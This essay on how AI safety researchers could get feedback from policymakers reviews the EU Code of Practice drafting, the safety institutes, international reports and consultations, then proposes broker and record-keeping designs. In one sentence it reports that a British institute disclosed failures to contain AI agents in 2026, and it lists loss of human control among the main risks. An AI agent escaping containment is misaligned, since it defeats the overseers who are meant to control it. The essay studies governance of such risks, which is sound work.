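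The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code and to serve as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Some of them were AI safety researchers, who could therefore work on the text directly instead of having to get a drafter's attention. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause a global catastrophe, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

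The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants. They could comment on each draft in online meetings or in writing within two weeks. Companies that provide models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The drafters received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second five weeks later, the third in March 2025 and the final version in July. A participant who failed to persuade the drafters in November could therefore try again in December, whereas the ozone panel took about seven months to answer one question. The chairs warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that suggestions they had accepted might not survive to the final version. They added that they might not have got to the unchanged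 passages yet, so participants couldn't treat a lack of changes as agreement or refusal.

### What changed and why

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) includes short notes throughout its safety section on what the chairs changed since the second draft and, usually, why.

| Second draft | Third draft | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Companies forecast when their models will reach each level of risk | They forecast only dangerous capabilities | Harm is harder to predict than capabilities |
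| Companies re-evaluate models every six months | They re-evaluate when something relevant changes | A fixed cycle creates unnecessary work |
| Companies adopt specific security measures | They meet a security goal by whatever means they choose | The list was too prescriptive |
| Companies assess whether they are following their own safety framework | No such assessment | Too much paperwork for the benefit |
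| Companies publish their frameworks and model reports | They publish them only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Closer fit with the AI Act |
| Companies keep incident records for 12 months | They keep them for 36 months | 12 months was too short |

Majone wanted analysts to identify specific constraints rather than simply declare something infeasible, and these notes come close to that. The last row also shows that not every change favoured companies. The chairs removed numerical performance indicators partly because a company could meet an indicator without achieving its purpose, a technical objection that a safety researcher might well have raised.

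The note on outside assessors is the most useful for designing a licence. The second draft had called for independent experts to assess some models before release. Participants objected that there weren't enough qualified assessors, and some worried that assessors might not protect trade secrets. The chairs kept the requirement but delayed it until November 2025 and let companies turn down an assessor who wouldn't agree to confidentiality. A year later, Illinois legislators also responded to similar worries about audits by allowing extra time and protecting confidential material. Because similar objections came up in both Brussels and Illinois, a researcher can reasonably plan for them in the next draft.

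The chairs also asked participants to criticise an exemption they had added to their text for models derived from ones that companies had already shown to be safe. The exemption was meant to avoid repeating the same tests, but the chairs feared that a loose definition would create a big loophole. This gave researchers a narrow question that they had the expertise to answer, and 19 days to answer it.

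The notes usually attribute an objection to "stakeholders", sometimes adding that it came mainly from model providers, so a reader can't tell whether one company complained or 200 organisations did. Because the notes explain changes to the text, a participant whose idea never got into a draft would usually find nothing in them about why the chairs ignored it.

### The argument over discrimination

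The published reasons were mostly legal or practical, but a dispute over discrimination suggests that there were political ones too. In the second draft, large-scale illegal discrimination was on the list of risks that every provider of a highly capable model had to assess. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies need to assess only in some circumstances. They wrote that some of the risks they had taken off the mandatory list were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports a related explanation from the drafters: companies that build products with a general-purpose model should take responsibility because its developers can't know all the ways in which others will use it.

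Civil society groups replied in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that such risks arise in the model as well as in the product. In response to a second argument, that the change would make compliance easy because many companies already used a similar safety framework, they said that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters had cited made no serious attempt to address human rights. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act also objected, telling the responsible commissioner in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary.

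Despite the objections, discrimination did not return to the main list. The four systemic risks in the final Code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Two other explanations for the change came from outside the official process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording in confidential papers to ask for discrimination to become optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes a closed meeting at which a participant said that the requirements on AI companies had to be reduced so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation.

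The order of events doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most advanced capabilities, and less capable models can discriminate too, so the chairs could have reached the same decision without any lobbying. Critics would need a different response to each explanation. If the obstacle was legal, evidence that discrimination begins in training might help. If the Commission feared that companies would refuse to sign, such evidence would probably achieve nothing, and critics would have to find a large developer willing to accept the duty or get it into a law that applies to everyone.

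The Commission had grounds for that fear. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. A voluntary code has little effect if the largest developers reject it, so each of them had some veto power. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give companies just enough to get them to sign. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that the US government had added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter opposing the Code. In July Meta refused to sign anyway, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

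### Who heard the companies' objections

Model providers had much better access to the drafters than other participants did. In the general meetings, participants couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an app, others voted on them, and the organisers normally took about the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

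Providers should arguably be treated differently, since they would have to carry out the measures and know most about what is workable. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

For a feedback loop, researchers' lack of access to meeting records matters more than their exclusion from the meetings. In its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with every participant. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes never arrived, but the group relied partly on anonymous interviews, so this claim needs some caution. If the sources are right, researchers lost the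 best available account of what the companies objected to and how strongly, which they could have used to revise their proposals without attending the workshops.

Written comments may also have lost detail before they reached the drafters. According to the same investigation, outside consultants from three firms reviewed or summarised them, and all three firms had ties to model providers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But even a neutral summary could leave out the detail that made a suggestion workable.

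### The AI Office's requests for evaluations

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, later confirmed that the Code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models from August 2026. Checking whether companies have handled the named risks requires tests, and some of those risks had no good tests. The AI Office asked outside organisations to develop evaluations and benchmarks, and many applied in groups. CeSIA, the French think tank, is working on evaluations of harmful manipulation.

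Here officials told researchers what they lacked, whereas in a consultation researchers bring their own ideas and officials choose among them. The goals of the Vela programme came from test-ban negotiators' problems in much the same way. Researchers could be fairly sure that somebody would use the result. The feedback is mostly technical, because an official can say that a test is unreliable or too expensive without discussing whether ministers want to enforce the rule behind it.

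CeSIA's head sees the request as evidence that policymakers can already direct research when they want to. The example supports this, but it is only one request, and it came after a law had passed. The head also concedes that researchers were too slow to produce some of the work that would have helped with the Code, such as better models of how AI could cause a disaster. The third draft also showed other gaps that researchers could have worked on. For example, in illustrating how a company might define an unacceptable cyber risk, the chairs noted that the security measures the company would need did not yet exist.

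### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes test advanced models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers, and study how to make such tests more reliable. Their governments set their priorities. Outside researchers can contribute through joint projects and, in Britain, research grants.

The institutes and AI developers have a working feedback loop on how to secure models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their systems and explained how they had fixed them. The British institute has also published unfavourable results, and was among the organisations that disclosed failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. But researchers learn little from this loop about whether ministers would support a licence.

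Researchers could learn more about politics when the two governments renamed their institutes, because the announcements showed which arguments had lost favour. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. However, neither government was responding to a particular proposal.

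Both institutes are inside government departments, so their staff probably hear political reasons that never reach the public. The American one belongs to NIST, whose employees told the Center for AI Policy that they had no interest in hosting a regulator. A researcher who takes a job at either institute may well learn why officials dropped an idea, but would find it harder to tell former colleagues, because civil servants can't freely publish what ministers or their advisers say in private.

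### International scientific reports

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the British summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Around 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The second edition came out in February 2026. The report summarises evidence about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them, but it doesn't recommend policies.

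Government nominees comment on the text, but the writers keep control of it because, unlike IPCC reports, it doesn't need government approval. This protects the findings from diplomatic bargaining, but it also means there is no public record of which sentences governments disliked.

Some of the International AI Safety Report's influence is easy to trace. The chairs of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took their definition of a fully open model from the report's 2025 edition. Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents, which probably made the chairs more likely to use it. Still, shared definitions make it easier for officials in different countries to discuss the same rule.

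In October 2025, Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, complained that an update to the report had left out superintelligence and existential risk. An outsider can't easily tell whether the writers thought the evidence was too weak, considered these subjects outside the update's scope, or censored themselves as some advocates do. A list of the subjects they considered but left out, with a reason for each, would have made this clear.

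The UN set up a newer version of this arrangement in August 2025, when the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members who serve as individuals. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so, like the ozone panel, it can describe options but not recommend one. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American officials argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. This was a clear political reason for rejecting the panel itself, so researchers can't address it by improving the panel's reports.

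At the Global Dialogue, governments discuss the panel's work and hear from companies, academics and civil society. The UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. As of December 2026, it is too early to know whether governments will respond to the panel's findings or just take note of them.

The Dialogue attracted 1,534 written submissions. CeSIA, an advocacy group, counted fewer than 1 per cent that explicitly discussed existential risk and more than 200 that called for "red lines". It later read the submissions flagged for AI pursuing its own goals and judged that only around ten were about extinction or a similar catastrophe. These counts show what organisations chose to write, which is poor evidence of what governments would accept. The red-lines submissions would be more useful to a delegate who wanted to know how many groups supported a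 particular limit on AI, if they proposed the same lines.

### Public consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States

Governments also ask the public for comments on AI, and researchers can reply like anyone else. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations, looking at who responded, how officials had prepared and publicised them, and whether the government showed what it had done with the comments.

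| Country and subject | Time to comment | Submissions | What officials published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | About nine weeks | 510 | A response linking comments to planned measures |
| United States, open AI models, 2024 | Five weeks | 326 | A report that didn't show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia, national AI plan, 2024 | Eight days | 73 | A final plan with much the same structure and content as the draft |

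Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop". Colombia is the clearest example. The science ministry released its final plan six days after comments closed and said that citizens had improved it, but didn't identify any changes made in response to the comments. Academics had sent more than half of the submissions, so a lack of informed replies can't explain the omission. When Aaronson and Moreno asked how it had used the comments, the ministry said that its technical team had analysed them carefully and incorporated relevant contributions.

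The verdict seems harsh on Australia. Officials there also held roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Their response addressed individual submissions, including ones from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous member of the public, and linked requests for specialist oversight to a new temporary group of experts. Aaronson and Moreno still don't classify the government as responsive, because they think it didn't really change its policies. But a government can listen to a proposal and reject it for a good reason, and a researcher who wants to revise the proposal needs to hear that reason.

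Much of the paper is about whether the respondents represented the public, which matters more for democratic legitimacy than for learning whether a licence is workable. The three countries are also a favourable sample in one respect, because Aaronson and Moreno chose governments that had published the comments they received. Canada, for example, withholds comments for privacy reasons, so researchers there can't see which objections others raised.

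### Early access to American models

Researchers could learn a lot about licensing from a channel the US government now has with AI developers, but the government isn't sharing what it learns. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

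Later events made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

In this system, the government chooses the questions and developers hand over their models. The developers presumably learn what officials objected to, since they need to know what to change, but other researchers don't. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

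Officials have a good reason to keep detailed accounts of how a model could help an attacker secret, because publishing them might help one, but that doesn't explain why they withhold the procedure. Somebody designing a licence would want to know who makes the decision, what evidence they ask for, whether 30 days is long enough, and what a developer has to do before officials lift a restriction. The answers would be better evidence of political feasibility than a survey of staffers, because they would show what an administration that says it opposes licensing has been willing to do.

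### Where political reasons travel

| Channel | Who sets the question | What experts deliver | What researchers hear back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Act and the AI Office | Draft rules and comments | Practical and legal reasons for changes |
| AI Office requests | The AI Office | Tests | Technical feedback |
| UK and US institutes | Government | Test results and methods | Technical fixes by developers |
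| International AI Safety Report | Governments set the scope | A summary of evidence | Comments from nominees, mostly unseen by outsiders |
| UN panel and Dialogue | The General Assembly sets the scope | Yearly report and submissions | Governments' general positions |
| Public consultations | The ministry or agency | Comments | Reasons in Australia, little elsewhere |
| US early access | The administration | Models, from developers | Nothing public |

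The AI Office's requests, the two institutes and the International AI Safety Report carry almost only technical findings. The UN Dialogue also carries political positions, but a government's general view of AI governance is little help in wording a clause. Researchers got the most usable reasons from the Code of Practice, followed by the Australian response, though in both cases officials gave mainly practical and legal explanations. The political explanations for the Code came from leaked lobbying papers, a closed meeting and open letters.

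Officials have understandable reasons for recording practical objections instead of political ones. They don't mind writing "The evaluators aren't ready", but writing "Meta might not sign" would invite other companies to make the same threat. The practical objection can also be the true one, as the shortage of assessors probably was. A researcher who reads such a note should fix the practical problem first. If officials then raise a different objection, the original one was probably not the main obstacle.

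The Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs attended the provider workshops, met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament, and decided what to cut. Several are researchers who still write about AI governance. They can probably say which measures were cut for lack of evidence and which were cut because a company or government wouldn't accept them, without naming the company or government.

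## Designs for a standing feedback loop

Nobody is responsible for collecting what the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice or the sponsors of California's SB 53 learned and passing it to whoever designs the next proposal. In 2026, one writer proposed an organisation that would do something similar for technical research. Older programmes that bring scientific advice to legislatures do other parts of this work, and a few have better evidence behind them.

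### Asking policymakers what they would regulate

According to *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, a 2026 essay, information about AI policy mostly travels in one direction. Think tanks and advocacy groups tell policymakers about risks and possible rules, but nobody tells technical researchers what policymakers would need before they could pass a particular law. The EU's AI Office asks for technical work, but only to carry out an existing law.

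A later version of the proposal describes how a new organisation could fill the gap:

1. Its staff ask policymakers what they want to regulate, and what they would regulate if the right tools existed.
2. A technical team, in-house or outside, works only on the tools that those answers call for.
3. The staff turn the result into a policy proposal that explains how a law could use it.
4. They take the proposal back to the policymakers.

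The precedents it cites are Vela Uniform and the factory-gate monitoring for the 1987 missile treaty.

There is good evidence that governments lack tools. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of the technology. Both the EU and the United States wanted developers to report large training runs, for example, but nobody had a method for verifying that a run was taking place. Many kinds of risk had no tests. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) adds that policymakers promoted watermarks, hidden marks for identifying AI-generated content, although it was uncertain how well they would work.

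Yet governments adopted the rules despite these gaps. The EU passed its AI Act and asked for the missing tests afterwards. Missing tools seem to hinder carrying out a law more than adopting it, so the new organisation might help more with enforcing laws than with passing them. Treaties could be an exception, because a government has less reason to accept limits if it can't check that its rivals are obeying them.

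CeSIA's head objected that policymakers can already direct research by asking a think tank for it, as the AI Office did with its evaluations. On this view, they rarely ask because they have other priorities or don't understand the danger. For example, in mid-2026 the United States still didn't require orders for synthetic DNA to be screened. Screening could stop somebody from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, it is fairly cheap, experts have recommended it for years, and the US government's own AI Action Plan mentioned it. It isn't clear that more research would have led to a requirement.

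The proposal's author replied that one request, made after a law had passed, is not the same as a channel that is always open. The author also argued that political will is growing, citing support from several parties for a British bill on superintelligence and a special meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. If the research takes longer than building political support, researchers who wait for that support will finish too late. The author accepted that starting early may produce tools nobody needs.

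### Whether policymakers go looking for research

Part of this dispute is whether policymakers seek out research they could use. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on this question, conducted with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities.

In the first, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They could give up some of the tickets to learn what a study had found about programmes for young children. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth roughly $36, and more if the study had a large sample. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates after seeing a result.

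In the second experiment, researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. The letters are cheap and had worked in several trials. Of the mayors invited, 37.9 per cent came. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points. If the invitation made no difference to mayors who stayed away, 100 invitations produced about four extra adoptions.

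These mayors valued research and acted on it, but many hadn't found it for themselves. This supports the proposal's author, because policymakers may fail to ask for research they would use. It doesn't refute CeSIA's head, because nobody lobbies against reminder letters and a mayor can introduce them without winning a vote. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would affect harder and more expensive policies as much. They also had a trusted partner in the confederation, whose members are municipal governments, and few AI safety groups could find a partner with that kind of trust.

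The proposal has a weakness that neither side raised. A policymaker risks nothing by agreeing to regulate training runs once somebody can verify them, and one who opposes regulation can safely blame the missing tool. Staff should therefore ask for written commitments instead of opinions. They could ask ten offices to name the tool that would lead them to sponsor a bill, build the easiest one, and count how many of the offices that named it go on to sponsor a bill. If hardly any do, CeSIA's head is probably right about those offices.

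### Brokers who match legislators with researchers

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration has the best evidence behind it of any design. Max Crowley and Taylor Scott of Pennsylvania State University took it from a pilot to a large trial. A broker first asks a congressional office about its goals and what it needs to know. The broker then searches a network of researchers who have agreed to respond quickly, trains them in how Congress works and what counts as lobbying, and brings the best matches to a meeting. The office might ask for a factsheet, a hearing witness or comments on a draft bill. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) calls this a feedback loop because the office's response to the work starts the next round.

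In the pilot, ten offices made 79 requests. About 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding, or less than four hours per request. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* reports that the pilot lasted 230 days, and that 37 per cent of requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem and 23 per cent for summaries of its causes. Most requests were therefore for existing knowledge. A broker for AI policy might find the same, in which case many offices would need a good memo more than a new research programme.

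Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, then tested the model in a 2019 randomised trial that assigned 96 congressional offices either to a broker or to a control group that received publicly available research. Over six months, 23 per cent more of the offices with a broker introduced a bill on children or families that contained research language. These offices also rated research 7 per cent more highly as a way to understand issues. But they valued using it directly to design policy, the use that matters most for a licensing bill, no more than the control group did.

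"Research language" included calls for further studies, so a bill that merely asked for a report could count. The trial shows that brokers can change what staffers write, but not that the bills were better or more likely to pass. Crowley and Scott note in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking*, an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. That is only a correlation, and sponsors who cite evidence may also work harder to pass their bills.

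The trial also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the programme or ordinary training materials. Researchers in the control group became less active in policy and less inclined to think that policy engagement improved their research. Those in the programme stayed about as active and became more convinced that it did. This is some evidence that contact with policymakers influences research, although it comes from researchers' own reports.

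Crowley and Scott helped develop the model they tested. Guillot-Wright and Oliver evaluated it separately in *Improving the Influence of Evidence*, but they also co-authored the trial. They point out that few organisations manage to evaluate this kind of work well, so the broker model may look better than its rivals partly because it has been tested.

In AI governance, the main drawback is that brokers start from what an office already wants. A staffer who has never thought about losing control of an AI system won't ask how to prevent it. A broker working on AI governance would also have to show the staffer a draft clause and ask what is wrong with it. The broker should record refusals too, since a count of requests leaves out the proposals that nobody wanted.

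### Fellowships and visits

A fellowship puts a technical expert inside a government office, where they can see why drafts fail. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that TechCongress, a non-profit, had placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress by 2026, including 15 that January. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its alumni had become congressional staffers by the end of 2025. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme for experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, who spend up to two years in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. Rutgers lists the pay as $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, so a two-year fellow costs at least $156,000 before training and overheads.

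These programmes mostly count placements and later jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, for example, reports to donors that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is an excellent result for a programme meant to bring expertise into government, but it is less clearly good for a feedback loop, which needs some fellows to return to research or at least join a think tank that does it. Fellows also owe confidentiality to the office they work for. A programme meant to produce feedback could pay for three more months in a research group, where the fellow would write up general lessons that the office had approved.

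Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, founded in 2009, brings officials to academics instead. Its Policy Fellows are mostly officials who keep their government jobs and visit academics with their own questions. The academics hear directly what an official is struggling with, and can call the same person a month later with a revised idea. A visit takes much less time than a two-year placement, but academics probably learn less about an office's internal arguments from a visitor than they would by working there.

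Fellowships can also look like a way for donors to buy influence. Fortune (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellowship doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. It had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats.

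The party figures are a good answer to a charge of partisanship, but not to the worry about donors, who could influence both parties at once. Other interests can use the same method. In January 2026, as Congress worked on digital currency laws, *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows* announced the Bitcoin Policy Institute's own fellows in congressional offices.

### Assessment offices inside a legislature

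Congress once had its own experts on new technology at the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied questions for committees until lawmakers closed it in 1995. Its board had equal numbers of members from each party, and its budget was under $25 million, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*.

Congress closed the office despite its balanced board and small budget. Republicans had just won the House for the first time in 40 years and wanted to show that they were cutting waste. Senator Connie Mack argued that the office only produced information that other agencies could gather, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, replied that no other agency could take on its work. The head of the General Accounting Office, one of the agencies that Mack had in mind, agreed that the GAO would find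 it difficult to take over the work while it was losing staff.

That agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, set up a technology assessment team in 2019. The team began with 49 staff and has grown to more than 100, according to doc.surf's *Office of Technology Assessment*. People still dispute whether it fully replaces the old office. Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025) quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor, who valued the old office for advising Congress before special interests had formed around a technology.

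Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is a more modest and longer-lived version, best known for briefings that MPs can read in a few minutes. Legislators seem to like this kind of help. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, those interviewed unanimously preferred independent research agencies, like the one that analyses health insurance bills for them, to other ways of getting more evidence into health policy.

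An assessment office can show researchers which questions legislators care about, but its reports don't usually explain why a party rejected a proposal. It could help more by publishing a yearly list of the questions members ask, with their names removed. The closure also matters for anyone who wants the new Congress to create an AI office in 2027. If Democrats create it alone, the next Republican majority may treat it as a Democratic office.

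### Rehearsing a crisis with officials

In a crisis exercise, officials play their own roles in a simulated emergency while the organisers give them new information every hour or so. Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe flu pandemic in 2016 and showed that the country's plans were inadequate. Officials still hadn't carried out many of the resulting recommendations when Covid-19 arrived.

An AI exercise could start with an incident like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. In the second hour, the organisers ask who can order the company to shut its systems down. If nobody in the room has that power, the officials will see why someone might want a containment law, and the organisers can give them a draft clause to use for the rest of the day. A lawyer may find that the clause takes effect only after a hearing, which would be far too late. The exercise would take a day of perhaps 20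 people's time and several weeks of preparation.

An organiser who supports the clause will be tempted to write a crisis that only the clause can solve, so someone sceptical of it should write half of the events. These should include one in which using the power does harm, for example by cutting off a model that hospitals rely on. Officials may also act more boldly in an exercise than they would with companies and voters watching, so their choices are better evidence of which powers they lack than of which they would vote for.

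### A shared record of reactions

Advocates, fellows and brokers could all write down what they hear in a shared record. Unlike a Policy Delphi survey, the record would collect reactions as they happen. An entry might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Licence for large training runs, draft 3, section 4 |
| Date | March 2027 |
| Who reacted | Senior Senate staffer, Republican |
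| Reaction | Won't recommend that the senator sponsor it |
| Reason | The department has no inspectors and the bill doesn't pay for any |
| Source of the view | The staffer's own |
| What would change it | Money for 50 inspectors; would then suggest co-sponsoring |
| Who wrote the entry | Advocacy group that supports licensing |

Aviation has a useful precedent. American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. NASA isn't the regulator, and people who report promptly get some protection from penalties, so they have reasons to be frank. Advocates get no such benefit from writing up a bad meeting. Donors could give them a reason to do it by paying for the time and making entries a condition of their grants. At 15 minutes each, entries for all 406 of the Center for AI Policy's congressional meetings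 would have taken about 100 hours.

The record could also mislead people. If five advocates visit the same staffer, one objection may turn into five entries, so the person who keeps the record needs to know the offices' names even though readers don't. Researchers who see a long list of refusals may all abandon an idea at once. A company's lobbyists would also find a list of effective objections useful. The full record should therefore be open only to researchers who agree to its rules, with a general summary for everyone else.

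### Safeguards

To protect confidentiality, the note-taker can tell the staffer at the start what they plan to record, and let the staffer strike anything out at the end. Whoever keeps the record can also hold back details until at least five offices have raised the same point. This would delay some feedback from small committees, but staffers will stop talking if they recognise themselves in the record.

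A feedback loop needs, at minimum, equal numbers of meetings with each party. Hiring brokers who have worked for each party would help more, as would reporting the two parties' objections separately so that an average doesn't hide a disagreement. The funding matters as much as the staff. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of attacks by administration officials on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. A broker funded by donors linked to that movement should expect questions about it in Republican offices, and should publish every donor's name before anyone asks.

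TechCongress takes no money from technology companies and lets no funder provide more than 20 per cent of its budget. An AI broker could adopt both rules, though the second requires at least five donors, and five with the same views would make it little more independent than one would. Refusing company money also doesn't stop companies from influencing the loop through the staffers they meet. The broker should therefore note in each entry of the record whether an objection came from a company, if the staffer is willing to say.

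With government funding, the opposite risk is that officials will commission only research that suits current policy. The organisation could reserve perhaps a third of its research time for proposals no office has requested. In Britain in February 2020, lockdowns would have been one such proposal.

Finally, the team should keep proposals on record even after policymakers reject them. It can file each one with its latest draft, the reasons for the refusal (with dates) and a list of events that would justify another attempt, such as an accident, an election or a similar law elsewhere. Someone should check that list every few months. A researcher who had shelved a proposal for mandatory audits after California dropped them would then have revived it when Illinois began to consider them.

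### Twelve months with one proposal

A small team of two brokers, a legislative drafter and a research coordinator could combine the best-supported parts of these designs. Suppose the team starts in January 2027 with a proposal to let a federal agency stop a dangerous training run.

| Month | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down what the law must achieve and which changes would defeat it; asks 20 outside forecasters for the chance of adoption by the end of 2028, if someone seriously tries | Statement of purpose and first estimates |
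| 2 | Asks 20 offices, ten from each party, about their own concerns; drafts a short bill | A draft that names the agency, threshold and penalty |
| 3–4 | Shows the offices the draft; asks which clause would stop them from supporting it and what they would do if it changed | Dated entries in the record |
| 5–7 | Answers simple questions within days; starts work on one missing tool; tests the draft in a one-day exercise | Memos, exercise notes and perhaps a prototype |
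| 8 | Revises the draft and checks each change against the statement of purpose | Second draft, with a reason for each change or refusal |
| 9–10 | Returns to the same offices and visits 20 new ones | Second set of reactions |
| 11 | Asks the forecasters again, showing the record to half of them | Revised estimates |
| 12 | Continues, hands the draft to an advocate, or shelves it | Published account without names |

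The original offices might like the second draft better simply because they have come to know the team, so the design also includes new offices. The team would randomly assign ten of these to see the first draft and ten to see the second. If three of the first ten were willing to support the bill and five of the second, the difference could easily be chance, so the team should pay more attention to whether the old objections have disappeared.

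At the pilot's rate, 20 offices would make about 158 requests, which would take researchers about 576 hours. The team's salaries would total roughly $540,000 if everyone earned the middle of Horizon's range. The missing tool might cost far more than that, and three months is only long enough to prototype a simple one. If nobody could build the tool in time, the second draft would have to include a plan for what the agency should do until it exists.

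The team can't plan for a policy window, but from the end of the second month it would always have a draft to offer. If an accident happened in May, the team could skip the remaining steps and give a sponsor the current text with a list of known objections. If brokers promise offices that they won't lobby, a separate advocate should make any request for votes.

### Measuring success

The team would have recorded its estimates, so it could later compare them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score:

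score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the bill fails, a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01. If the bill passes, the same forecasts score 0.49 and 0.81. The team can't tell from a single bill which forecaster is better, so it should also ask about smaller events, such as whether a committee will hold a hearing by June or whether the department will oppose the bill. Ten proposals with five such questions each would give 50 results, though questions about the same bill tend to turn out alike.

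The forecasters who saw the record should score better than those who didn't, and both groups should beat the simple rule of always answering with the base rate. If 5 per cent of similar bills get a hearing, always answering "5 per cent" will score about 0.05 on average. A forecaster who does worse than that after reading hundreds of entries has gained nothing from them.

A low forecast can look accurate because it led advocates to give up. If they drop every proposal that forecasters rate below 10 per cent, none of those proposals will pass, whatever their real chances were. The team should therefore score a forecast of adoption only when someone made a serious attempt. It could also pick one in five low-rated proposals at random and pursue them anyway. This would be expensive, but without it nobody would find out which proposals advocates were wrong to drop.

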